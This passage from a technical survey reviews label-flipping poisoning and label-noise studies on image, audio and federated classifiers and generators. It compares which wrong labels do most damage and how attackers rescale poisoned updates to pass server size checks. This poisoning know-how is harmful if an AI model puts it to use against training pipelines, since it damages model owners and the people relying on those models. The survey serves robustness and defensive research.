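$$\ell=\max\Big\{0,\;1+\max_{j\neq y'} w_j\cdot x - w_{y'}\cdot x\Big\}.$$

The gradient helps explain why they favour the highest-scoring wrong class. As long as the model still ranks the true class $y$ first, the gradient is $x$ for the weights $w_y$, $-x$ for the weights $w_{y'}$ and zero for all other classes. Its size is therefore $\sqrt2\,\|x\|$ for every wrong label. Unlike under cross-entropy, a low-scoring wrong label doesn't produce a larger gradient than a high-scoring one, and it has a larger score gap to close.

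For non-convex models such as deep networks, their rule of thumb is to choose the label with the largest loss. This is the opposite of choosing the highest-scoring wrong class, which has the smallest loss of any wrong label. They give no proof of the rule and no experiment comparing the two choices.

Their experiments suggest that simple label flips do little to deep networks at low rates. They added mislabelled copies of training images equal to 3% of the training set. On handwritten digits, this lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, from 92.35% to 90.83%, but that of a convolutional network only from 99.13% to 99.12%. On CIFAR-10, the larger network ResNet-18 fell from 94.95% to 94.79%. An attack that altered the images but kept their labels lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points at the same rate.

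One result from Lu and colleagues is hard to explain. When they added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the accuracy of two neural networks on the digits fell by at most 0.1 points. The majority argument would explain this if the wrong labels had been spread evenly over the other nine digits, because the correct label would hold 50% and each wrong one under 6%. But under their stated rule for this dataset, $y'=10-y$, most digits would have the correct label and a single wrong one in equal numbers, and by the majority argument the networks' predictions should then be close to a coin toss between the two. Lu and colleagues cite the known robustness of networks to heavy label noise, but this does not resolve the difference between the two cases.

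### Labels chosen to reverse the training step

An attacker who can follow the training can compute which label does the most harm at each step. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies this case for logistic regression. Several workers send training data to a server, which averages the gradients. One malicious worker controls a share $k$ of the data and may relabel a share $b$ of it, so at most $k\times b$ of all labels are wrong. This attacker can read the model's parameters and everyone's data, and chooses new flips in every epoch.

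The goal is to make the actual update point as far away as possible from the update that honest labels would produce. Let $\Delta_c$ be the honest update to the weights of class $c$. These updates add up to zero over all classes, and the rule for choosing a label then simplifies to

$$y'=\arg\min_c\;\Delta_c\cdot x.$$

The product $\Delta_c\cdot x$ measures how much the honest update would change the score of class $c$ for the input $x$. The attacker picks the class whose score honest training would lower the most, and trains the model to raise that score instead.

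Whether the most damaging label is a near or a far class depends on the stage of training. At the start, when the model gives every class the same probability and the classes are equal in size, $\Delta_c$ is proportional to $\mu_c-\mu_G$, where the means are those of the raw inputs. The rule then selects the class whose mean is least aligned with $x$, usually a dissimilar one. Later, the examples the model still gets wrong dominate the honest update. If the model gives too much probability to "cat" on many dog photographs, honest training will lower the cat score for similar inputs, and the rule can select "cat". The most damaging label for a photograph can therefore change during training, and a fixed relabelling of the dataset cannot reproduce this change.

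El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe their algorithm as optimal at each epoch. That holds when the attacker may relabel every example under their control, but not always when they may change only a limited number of labels. In the two-class version, the attacker computes $s_i=\Delta\cdot x_i$ for each example and tries to minimise the sum of $s_i y_i$, with labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1. The algorithm chooses the examples with the smallest $s_i$. Suppose two examples have $s=(-1,5)$ and correct labels $(0,1)$, and the attacker may flip only one label. The algorithm flips the first and lowers the sum from 5 to 4, but flipping the second would lower it to 0. Ranking the possible flips by how much each lowers the sum would correct this.

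The attack is still strong. With two classes, corrupting 0.1% of the labels in each epoch reduced accuracy by about 6%, and corrupting up to 25% kept the model at the level of random guessing. With ten classes, a 5% budget reduced accuracy by 10–19%. For the same number of flips, the attacker gained more from controlling a larger share of the data than from relabeling a larger share of the data they controlled, because a wider choice of examples allows better-placed flips.

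El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also tested an attack that steers the model towards chosen parameters. In the ten-class experiments, they took these parameters from a model that had learned the next-index rule, but the attacker could flip to other labels in each epoch. When the attacker corrupted a larger share of the data, the steered attack was somewhat less effective than the one that opposed the honest update, at least with two classes.

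These results assume a linear model trained on raw pixels, an attacker with full knowledge, and a server that takes a plain average. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi note that the same formula applies to the last layer of a deep network at any given step, with the features in place of the pixels. But the earlier layers change the features after every step, so the most harmful label for the last layer may not be the most harmful for the whole network. Even for logistic regression, making the best choice in each epoch may not produce the best attack over a full training run. An attacker may also want a small disturbance instead of a large one. The gradient-based rule that Sun and colleagues proposed for federated learning selects the wrong class with the smallest gradient.

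### The fewest flips that change one answer

Some attackers want to change the model's answer for a single input, such as their own loan application. The natural measure of difficulty is then the smallest number of training labels they must flip. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* analyses this number for linear classifiers with two classes. It counts a set of flips as successful if some linear boundary fits all the labels after the flips and also gives the attacker's desired answer on the chosen input.

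Finding this minimum is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The paper therefore computes lower and upper bounds. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the chosen input with the desired label to the training data, trains a classifier, and counts the original examples that the classifier gets wrong, which are the ones to relabel. In one case, relabelling two handwritten zeros as fours, out of well over a thousand training examples, was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify another zero as a four.

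The average upper bound on the number of flips varies widely between datasets and is higher for the more similar classes, the opposite of what their similarity would suggest. For zeros and fours, it was about 11 flips among 1,404 training examples, or less than 1%. For pullovers and shirts, which look much more alike, it was about 1,390 among 10,800, or 13%. Part of this difference probably comes from the definition, which requires the classifier to fit every label after the flips. The count therefore includes all the examples that a linear boundary would get wrong without any attack, and overlapping classes have many of these. For this reason, the figures can't show that distant classes are easier to attack.

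Even when a suitable boundary exists, the victim's training may not find it. Classifiers trained on the poisoned digits gave the chosen image the desired label only 17% of the time on average, compared with 98% for pullovers and shirts. Most of the lower bounds were close to zero, so the true minimum number of flips often remains uncertain. The analysis doesn't carry over to deep networks because they can fit almost any set of labels. After hardly any flips, some version of the network would give the desired answer, whether or not training would produce it in practice.

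*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) analyzes models closer to neural networks and also handles more than two classes. Its certificates give the exact number of label flips that a prediction can withstand. They rely on the known result that an infinitely wide network trained in certain ways is mathematically equivalent to a support vector machine or a regression model with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel.

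They then simplify the support vector machine. Its regularisation parameter, here $\rho$, limits how much influence any one training example can have. If $\rho$ is small enough that

$$\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{\rho},$$

where $Q_{ij}$ is the similarity of training examples $i$ and $j$, every example reaches this limit, whatever the labels are. For a test input $t$, the score of class $c$ is then proportional to the total similarity of the training examples with that label:

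$$s_c(t)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}Q_{ti}.$$

The prediction becomes a vote in which each training example counts toward its own label, weighted by its similarity to the test input. This makes the most damaging wrong label easy to find. Suppose the model predicts class $a$ and the attacker wants it to predict class $b$ instead.

- If a training example has label $a$ and positive similarity to the test input, the best new label is $b$. This narrows the gap by $2Q_{ti}$, because $a$ loses a vote and $b$ gains one. Any other wrong label narrows it by only $Q_{ti}$.
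- If an example has a third label and positive similarity, relabelling it as $b$ narrows the gap by $Q_{ti}$.
- If an example has negative similarity, it lowers the score of its own label, so the attacker relabels it as $a$. This narrows the gap by $2|Q_{ti}|$ if its label was $b$, and by $|Q_{ti}|$ if it was a third class.

The attacker makes the most effective flips first and stops when $b$ overtakes $a$. The smallest number of flips this takes, across every possible $b$, is the fewest that can change the answer, and the certificate is one less than that.

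Suppose the relevant training examples for a photograph of a dog are ten dogs, seven cats and two trucks, all equally similar to it. Relabelling two dogs as cats makes the vote 9 to 8 for "cat". Relabelling dogs as trucks takes four flips to change the answer, and the new answer is still "cat". Every label carries the same weight in this model, so nothing offsets the larger vote gap of a far label, and the wrong label that needs the fewest flips is usually the runner-up for the particular test input. This need not be the class closest to the training example being relabelled. The best wrong label could differ between two dog photographs in the training set only if the attacker had different test inputs in mind, or if one of the photographs had negative similarity to the test input.

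On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, whereas an earlier method certified none beyond 500. Their setup favours robustness because another network had computed the image features without using labels, and because the small regularisation parameter limits each label's influence, though it lowers accuracy somewhat.

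The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The output of a network whose narrowest layer has width $w$ differs from the infinite-width output by an amount that shrinks roughly as $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, so a real network may change its answer after fewer label flips than the certificate allows. The infinite-width model also keeps the similarities $Q$ between examples fixed throughout training. In an ordinary deep network, wrong labels can change the features and therefore these similarities, which the certificates don't account for.

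### When the two classes are easy to tell apart

Everything so far concerns classifiers. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) analyses models that generate images of a requested class. The attacker relabels images of a source class $s$ as a target class $t$, so that a request for $t$ sometimes produces an image that looks like $s$. In the paper's analysis, each flip has a larger effect when the two classes differ more.

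They assume that the generator learns the distribution of its training images exactly. If $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the true distributions of the two classes and $\beta$ is the share of source images among those labelled $t$, the generator learns the mixture

$$\tilde P_t=(1-\beta)P_t+\beta P_s.$$

The attacker can increase $\beta$ by relabelling more images, by controlling more participants, or by giving the relabelled images extra weight in training. Shah and Ghosh measure differences between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For small $\beta$, they derive

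$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,\tilde P_t)\approx \mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P_t)-\beta\,\chi^2(P_s\,\|\,P_t),$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,\tilde P_t)\approx \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\chi^2(P_s\,\|\,P_t),\qquad \chi^2(P_s\,\|\,P_t)=\int\frac{P_s(x)^2}{P_t(x)}\,dx-1.$$

The first line describes how far the generator's output for $t$ moves towards the source class. This shift is proportional to $\beta$ and to $\chi^2$, which is larger when the two classes are easier to tell apart. The second line describes how far the output moves away from the true target class, which a defender might notice. It grows only with $\beta^2$, so a small attack should do noticeable damage while giving a defender little to detect. A more distant source class increases both quantities by the same factor.

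The derivation requires the ratio between the two distributions to stay within fixed limits, so every image plausible for one class must have some reasonable probability under the other. This is believable for cats and dogs in small, blurry photographs, but much less so for trucks and deer. If the two classes don't overlap at all, $\chi^2$ is infinite and neither approximation holds. The second divergence is then exactly $-\ln(1-\beta)$, which is close to $\beta$ for small $\beta$, so the attacker loses the quadratic advantage for the pairs that the formula would rank as most affected.

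Shah and Ghosh's measurements on three image datasets roughly follow the trends the formulas predict, but the sizes of the values don't fit. In the mixture, $\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,\tilde P_t)$ cannot exceed $\ln(1/\beta)$, which is 0.69 at $\beta=0.5$, yet their estimate for cats relabelled as dogs at that level is 268.61. Either the estimation method greatly exaggerates the divergence, or the trained generator is far from the ideal mixture. They also tested only visually confusable pairs (3 and 2, 3 and 8, and cat and dog), with no dissimilar pair for comparison, so the predicted effect of separability remains untested.

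## Label-noise experiments without an attacker

Label noise means labels that are wrong but not meant to do harm, such as annotators' mistakes. To study it, researchers corrupt a fixed share of the training labels (the noise rate) in different patterns, train the same network on each version, and compare accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Their main finding is that the pattern of errors can matter as much as their number. Much of this research dates from 2017 to 2022 and uses small images and older networks, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the finding.

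### Adding wrong labels without removing correct ones

An early result suggested that networks are highly robust to label noise. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept each training image with its correct label and added $\alpha$ copies with labels drawn at random from all the classes. At $\alpha=100$, about 11 of every 101 labels on MNIST's handwritten digits were correct, compared with 10.1 if all were random. A convolutional network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a larger network kept 85% accuracy at $\alpha=10$.

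This design dilutes the correct labels by adding wrong ones, whereas a label flip replaces a correct label. The difference is large at high noise rates. Adding 20 noisy labels for each of MNIST's 60,000 training digits ($\alpha=20$) leaves all 60,000 clean labels, but reaching the same proportions by replacement would leave about 2,900. Rolnick and colleagues found that their network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy at $\alpha=10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha=50$. At $\alpha=20$ it would probably need around 4,000, which is far fewer than dilution leaves but more than replacement would. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct examples harms learning more than gaining wrong ones.

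They also tested whether it matters which wrong labels are most common. With $\alpha=20$ on MNIST, they favoured the classes a network most often confuses with the true class, the classes it least often confuses with the true class, or classes in random order. A parameter $\delta$ set the strength of the bias, from 0 (all wrong labels equally common) to 1 (the leading wrong label as common as the correct one). Until $\delta$ approached 1, all three orders gave about the same accuracy as uniform noise. Favouring random classes did slightly more harm than favouring confusable ones.

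The bias in this experiment was small in absolute terms. At $\alpha=20$, about one label in seven is correct, and under uniform noise each wrong class gets just under 10% of the labels. Raising $\delta$ to 1 gives the leading wrong class about one label in seven also, but the other eight wrong classes still share roughly 70%, so none of the three orders is close to a consistent class map.

Rolnick and colleagues attribute the tolerance to the way each training step averages gradients over a batch of examples. Gradients from randomly chosen wrong labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches made their networks more tolerant, as this account predicts. The explanation also implies that wrong labels should do more damage when their gradients all point in the same direction.

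### One wrong label per class or several

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) compares uniformly random flips with the next-index rule, which gives every relabelled example of a class the same wrong label. Peng and Jin trained a ResNet-18 network with the same settings for both, and trained it for longer at higher noise rates so that it saw correct labels equally often at every rate. The table gives the network's test accuracy in per cent.

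| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, next-index | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, next-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 94.17 | 78.96 | 75.54 |
| 9% | 95.11 | 94.15 | 77.33 | 75.83 |
| 23% | 90.18 | 91.28 | 67.68 | 74.05 |
| 33% | 89.19 | 87.99 | 63.71 | 62.44 |
| 50% | 85.35 | 40.72 | 61.65 | 33.39 |

When up to a third of the labels were wrong, the next-index rule was not clearly more damaging than random flips, and at 23% on CIFAR-100 it did less damage. Small differences in this table mean little, because the two networks trained on clean CIFAR-100 labels differ by 3.4 points when they should have performed alike.

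At 50% noise, the point above which a single wrong label outnumbers the correct one, the gap is far too large to be an accident. Choosing randomly between the two labels would halve the clean accuracy, to 47% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on CIFAR-100, which is not far above what Peng and Jin measured.

Other experiments showed an effect at lower noise rates. Shin and colleagues kept the noise rate at 40% but varied how much of it came from random flips rather than swaps between two classes. With ordinary training, accuracy rose on all three of their datasets as the random share grew.

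| Make-up of the 40% noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps only | 71.8% | 45.3% | 30.8% |
| 30% swaps, 10% random | 79.6% | 49.9% | 35.0% |
| 20% swaps, 20% random | 81.2% | 53.0% | 36.8% |

They also tried their confusion-matrix rule, which they call "nearest noise", on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as with swaps alone. At a 60% noise rate, accuracy was 36.3% with nearest noise and 35.9% with an even mix of swaps and random flips. Choosing confusable classes was not measurably more harmful than either alternative, although nearest noise might have done more harm if it had also used a single wrong label per class.

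Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, varied the number of wrong labels per class. They gave some CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, using one, two or five of the classes nearest to the true one, and trained models with methods designed to resist label noise. With CleanLab, a method that removes examples whose labels look wrong, accuracy was between 88% and 89% in all three cases at a 20% noise rate. At a 60% noise rate, it was 21.7% with one wrong label per class, 73.1% with two and 81.7% with five.

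These figures fit the majority thresholds of 50% for one wrong label and 67% for two. However, moving from one wrong label to five also added more distant classes, so the experiment changed both the closeness and the consistency of the wrong labels.

### Noise concentrated among similar examples

All the rules so far randomly pick which examples to relabel. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, showed how much the effect of wrong labels can change when the mislabelled examples resemble one another. They start from a $K$-nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the $K$ training examples most similar to a test input and predicts their most common label. Its accuracy depends on whether wrong labels outnumber correct ones among those neighbours.

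Let $y$ be the correct class of the test input, $a_i$ the share of its neighbours whose true class is $i$, and $T$ the noise transition matrix. A neighbour then has the label $j$ with probability $q_j=\sum_i a_iT_{ij}$. If the neighbours' labels are independent, the probability of a correct prediction is

$$Q=\sum_{\substack{n_1+\dots+n_C=K\\ n_y>n_j\ \text{for all}\ j\ne y}}\frac{K!}{n_1!\cdots n_C!}\;q_1^{n_1}\cdots q_C^{n_C},$$

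where $n_j$ is the number of neighbours with the label $j$. The sum runs over every combination in which the correct label is strictly the most common.

The formula becomes much simpler when all the neighbours truly belong to class $y$ and every wrong label in that class is the same. With a noise rate $\eta$,

$$Q=\sum_{n=\lceil (K+1)/2\rceil}^{K}\binom{K}{n}(1-\eta)^n\eta^{K-n}.$$

Take five neighbours and a noise rate of 20%. The prediction is correct if at least three neighbours kept their correct label, which has probability

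$$0.205+0.410+0.328\approx 0.942.$$

With 15 neighbours, the probability rises to 0.996. If the attacker or annotator instead spreads the wrong labels evenly over nine classes, the probability is 0.977 with only five neighbours, because two correct labels are enough for a correct vote when the three wrong ones all differ.

If the 20% of wrong labels instead fill one region, a test input inside it has almost only mislabelled neighbours, and one outside it has almost none. Accuracy is then about $1-\eta$, or 80%, and using more neighbours doesn't help. With five neighbours, the same number of identical wrong labels causes errors on 20% of inputs when concentrated and on about 6% when scattered.

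Drory and colleagues compared random and concentrated label errors in neural networks. To concentrate the errors, they computed features with a network trained on clean labels, used them to divide each class into clusters, and gave every example in one cluster the same wrong label. On MNIST with 20% noise, the network reached almost 100% accuracy when the errors were random and about 80% when they were concentrated. The network's output probabilities for a test image also resembled the mix of labels among the image's nearest neighbours, which supports using the formula as an approximation for networks.

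The approximation has limits. Drory and colleagues stopped training early to avoid memorisation, so their networks had less time to fit isolated wrong labels. The formula also treats the neighbourhoods as fixed, but training on wrong labels could change which examples have similar features.

### Noise that depends on the input

Real labelling errors fall between random scatter and solid clusters, because annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous examples. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data (2025)* compares two kinds of label noise on networks of linked items. Over ten rounds of generation, noise that depended only on the class affected all the examples of a class about equally often, while noise produced with a language model kept affecting the same ones.

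In *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, Algan and Ulusoy (2020) compared four patterns of label noise on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The first was uniformly random, the second followed a network's confusion matrix, and the third relabelled clusters of similar images. For the fourth, they trained a network to give informative probabilities to every class, used it to find images that resembled another class, and relabelled those images as that class. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

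| Noise rate | Random | Confusion matrix | Concentrated in clusters | Images that resemble another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| 35% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 76% |
| 55% | 87% | 80% | 68% | 57% |
| 65% | 85% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 81% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

Relabelling the images that resembled another class did the most harm at noise rates up to 55%. Noise based on the confusion matrix was about as harmful at 65% and by far the most harmful at 75%. A likely reason is that class-based noise at such rates makes a wrong label the most common one throughout a class, whereas input-dependent noise leaves some kinds of image with mostly correct labels.

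The ranking also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 at 35% noise, accuracy was 52% for both random and class-based noise, 38% for relabelled lookalikes and 31% for clusters. Both input-dependent patterns again lowered accuracy more than class-based noise, but this time clusters did more harm than lookalikes.

More training data did not improve accuracy when the label errors were among lookalikes. At a 35% noise rate, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 77% with a tenth of the training data and 76% with all of it, while under random noise it rose from 82% to 89%. The network could also learn the lookalike errors as if they were a real pattern, matching 83% of the noisy labels on a held-out validation set, compared with 58% under random noise. A developer who compared the networks by their accuracy on noisy validation labels would have chosen the one trained on lookalike errors, even though it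 was 13 points less accurate on clean images.

Oyen and colleagues separated two choices that these comparisons combine: which example to relabel and which wrong label to give it. In one test on artificial two-dimensional data, they picked examples at random but favoured the wrong classes that were most probable for each one. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy under class-based noise. It fell much more when they also chose examples deep inside their own class and gave each one its most probable wrong label, which was already harmful at noise rates of 10% and 20%. The choice of examples therefore had a much larger effect than setting the label per example.

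This seems to contradict Algan and Ulusoy, who found that harmful errors lay close to the boundary between classes. But both patterns create regions where wrong labels can outnumber correct ones, and the most damaging location may depend on how much the classes overlap. Oyen and colleagues also used a tiny network with 100 training examples per class, and in five dimensions the difference between input-based and class-based noise shrank as they added classes.

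More recent experiments use errors from trained models instead of hand-built patterns. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) compares labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, with random flips at the same error rate. It measures the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Training on BiomedCLIP's errors lowered the AUC by 0.09–0.11 more than random flips did on microscope images of tissue, and by 0.08–0.20 more on photographs of skin lesions. The tissue task has only two classes, so the extra harm there must come from which images had wrong labels.

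On chest X-rays the result reversed, and training on BiomedCLIP's labels gave an AUC 0.03–0.04 higher than training on randomly flipped labels. BiomedCLIP mostly distinguished normal X-rays from abnormal ones, which doesn't identify a specific disease but is informative about many of them. Errors that depend on the input can therefore preserve useful information that random flips destroy. For hernia, however, BiomedCLIP's AUC was 0.459, slightly worse than chance, so its labels pushed the classifier in the wrong direction.

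In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) control the source of ambiguity by degrading images, for example by lowering their contrast or adding specks. A varied group of classifiers then labels the degraded images. The classifiers mislabel a low-contrast dog as a cat, and a handwritten 5 as an 8 when specks close its gaps. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two established methods for training on noisy labels, failed on some of these errors but handled a comparable amount of noise from unreliable annotators. The errors may be harder to average out because the same type of degradation can affect many examples in the same way.

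### The same flips in different models

The effect of a noise pattern also depends on the model. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave uniformly random wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images. With 20% of the labels wrong on MNIST, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 83.0% for logistic regression, from 84.0% to 79.1% for a linear support vector machine, and only from 94.8% to 94.0% for a random forest. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by 5.0, 6.0 and 0.2 points, respectively.

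A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees (100 here), so many of their errors probably cancel out. Khan and Abusaqer varied only the rate and the model, so their results don't show whether random forests would resist a single repeated wrong label as well. The support vector machine lost more on Fashion-MNIST at 10% than at 20%, which suggests that differences of around a point are within the experiment's random variation.

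The effect of label noise also depends on what the model has to produce. Peng and Jin trained image generators on CIFAR-10 with the same random flips they had used for classifiers. At a 50% error rate, only 40.6% of the generated images matched the requested class, down from 94.1%, while the classifier kept 85.4% accuracy. The generator does worse because it also reproduces the mislabelled images, as in Shah and Ghosh's mixture model, while a classifier needs only to identify the most common label.

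### Why the results differ

The correct label's lead over the most common wrong one does not predict accuracy across these experiments. In the uniform-noise version of Rolnick and colleagues' MNIST test with 20 noisy labels per clean one, the lead was about 5 percentage points, and the network still performed well. In Shin and colleagues' test with 40% swaps, the lead was 20 points, yet ordinary training reached only 71.8% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a harder dataset, and the two experiments also gave the networks very different opportunities to memorise.

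Rolnick and colleagues showed the same images repeatedly with conflicting labels, so the network had no single wrong label to memorise for each image. Peng and Jin redrew the errors during training, with a similar effect. Shin and colleagues fixed each wrong label once, trained for 100 epochs and measured accuracy at the end, by which time the network could have fitted many of the errors. An attacker who flips labels in a stored dataset also fixes them once, so the victim's training schedule could affect the damage as much as the attacker's rule for choosing wrong labels does.

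The amount of correct data also differs. Peng and Jin trained a larger network on ImageNet and found that 50% random flips lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 50.8% with ten classes and from 64.5% to 45.9% with 100. On the full dataset of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 71.1% with the same amount of training, but rose to 74.8% when the noisy run trained for longer. The full dataset spreads the errors over more wrong classes, but this can't fully explain the smaller drop, since accuracy fell more with 100 classes than with ten. They did not test the next-index rule on ImageNet. By the majority argument, accuracy should still collapse there when about 50% of labels are flipped, regardless of the number of images.

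The evidence on closeness is much weaker than that on consistency and concentration. Rolnick and colleagues varied closeness but kept most of the noise spread over many classes, and nearest noise used similar classes but gave each class several wrong labels. Oyen and colleagues tried two definitions of the nearest class, one based on visual similarity and one on a trained network's features. With 40% of labels wrong and one wrong label per class, CleanLab reached 83.4% and 82.8%, but both definitions select a similar class. None of these studies gave each class one wrong label and compared using its nearest class with using its farthest at the same noise rate.

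## Attacks that only change labels

Label-noise experiments mostly measure overall accuracy. An attacker usually wants a particular mistake, such as trucks classified as cars, and can use every label flip to cause it. A few experiments have varied the wrong class in such attacks, and their results conflict on whether a class close to the true one works better.

### Classes that a model already confuses

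Tolpegin and colleagues tested whether relabelling does more damage to classes that a model already confuses. They trained federated models on correct labels and counted the mistakes on test images. For each dataset, they picked one pair of classes that the model often confused, one that it rarely confused and one in between. Malicious participants relabelled all their images of one class in the pair (the source) as the other (the target). The table shows how many percentage points the source class lost in recall (the percentage of its test images that the model classifies correctly), averaged over ten runs.

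| Dataset | Relabelling | Mistakes of this kind without poisoning | Recall lost, 30% of participants malicious | Recall lost, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | airplane to bird | 16 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | automobile to truck | 56 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | dog to cat | 200 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | trouser to dress | 18 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | coat to shirt | 51 | 28.7 | 58.9 |
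| Fashion-MNIST | shirt to T-shirt | 118 | 19.9 | 43.4 |

Tolpegin and colleagues concluded that an attacker can't easily predict the most vulnerable pair of classes from a clean model's mistakes. Airplane to bird was the rarest of the three CIFAR-10 mistakes they compared, yet changing airplane labels to bird caused the largest loss of recall at most of the poisoning levels tested.

Their measure puts confusable pairs at a disadvantage, though, because a class can't lose more recall than it had. The clean model recognised only about 69% of dogs, so a loss of 69.2 points means it no longer recognised any. Airplanes started from a higher recall, probably around 82%, so the model still recognised some after a loss of 70.5 points.

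Chance also has a large effect on the final recall. The shared model recovers quickly when malicious participants drop out, so the result depends on who takes part in the last rounds. With five malicious participants among 50, and five picked at random per round, the last round includes at least one of them in about 42% of runs. Tolpegin and colleagues compared runs with and without a malicious participant in the final round, and found that recall differed by 8.6 points for airplanes, 12.1 for automobiles and 15.6 for dogs, the order expected from the confusion counts. On Fashion-MNIST, the difference was 11.9 points for trousers, 38.1 for coats and 23.4 for shirts, so it was again smallest for the rarely confused pair.

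Another set of averages shows almost no difference between the CIFAR-10 pairs, with losses of 6.28, 6.22 and 6.12 points. The damage barely reached the eight classes outside the attack, whose recall changed by no more than 0.34 points in total. Recall for the target class rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points, presumably because the model had become more likely to predict it.

These experiments can't isolate the effect of the target class, because the source class also changes from pair to pair. None of their CIFAR-10 pairs is as dissimilar as truck and deer.

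### Picking the nearest class

Sun and colleagues kept the source class fixed and changed only the target. They studied what they call a semi-targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the model to stop recognising one class and doesn't care which wrong answer replaces it. A spammer, for example, gains equally whether a filter files the message under sport or politics.

Their experiments used 100 clients with 500 training images each, and the server picked ten clients per round. The attack started once the shared model had stopped improving. A compromised client relabelled all its images of the source class, trained on them together with some correctly labelled images, and then rescaled its update. Relabelling tends to produce an unusually large update $u$, which a server could reject on size alone, so the attacker sends

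$$u' = \frac{Q}{\|u\|}\,u,$$

where $Q$ is the typical size of an honest update.

The next table shows attack success when one client in 100 was compromised and took part about once every ten rounds. Sun and colleagues averaged the results for the first two methods over the possible target classes. The other two methods use the same rescaling and add a rule for choosing the target.

| Dataset | Plain flipping, average target | Rescaled, average target | Rescaled, nearest class mean | Rescaled, smallest last-layer gradient |
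|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.387 | 0.553 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.695 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.192 | 0.292 | 0.463 | 0.494 |
| Average | 0.140 | 0.185 | 0.515 | 0.361 |

Choosing the class with the nearest mean raised average success from 0.185 to 0.515. The advantage shrank as the attacker controlled more clients. With 5% of clients compromised, average success was 0.738 for the nearest class and 0.380 for the average target. With 10% compromised, it was 0.847 and 0.685. This fits the reasoning behind the rule, because an attacker who takes part in most rounds has less need for a change that survives averaging.

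Part of the gain could come from mistakes that the model would have made anyway, since a clean model also confuses the source class with its nearest neighbour more than with other classes. Sun and colleagues don't report how often a clean model makes this mistake. Such mistakes can't explain the MNIST result, because the network classified 99% of the other digits correctly and would probably have made few mistakes on the source digit without the attack. The CIFAR-10 network was much weaker, so these mistakes could be common even without the attack.

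The models in the CIFAR-10 comparison may also have differed in more than the attack. Accuracy on the nine other classes was 0.709 in the nearest-class runs and 0.596 in the rescaled runs with an average target, and one compromised client in 100 seems unlikely to cause a gap that large.

The gradient rule, which needs only images of the source class, beat the nearest-mean rule on two datasets but almost completely failed on Fashion-MNIST, where it scored 0.037. Sun and colleagues suggest that the distances between classes are harder to infer on that dataset. Yet the rule reached 0.900 there with 5% of clients compromised. Their algorithm chooses the target again each time a compromised client takes part, so it might have switched targets between rounds and partly undone its earlier poisoning.

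All these results come from a four-layer network and one source class per dataset, the third in the numbering (the digit 2 in MNIST, bird in CIFAR-10). Each figure is the highest success in 50 rounds, which favours attacks with brief peaks. Sun and colleagues compare the nearest class with an average over targets, so the results don't show that it was the best of the nine targets. They are still the most direct evidence in favour of a near class, because the source class stays the same throughout.

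### When the source class is rare

Both federated experiments used datasets with classes of equal size. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, attacked a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks only 2.7%. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, made the model classify 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6% with and without the attack.

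Overall accuracy hides damage to a rare class because it weights each class by its size. If class $c$ makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the test set and has recall $r_c$, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\sum_c \beta_c\, r_c .$$

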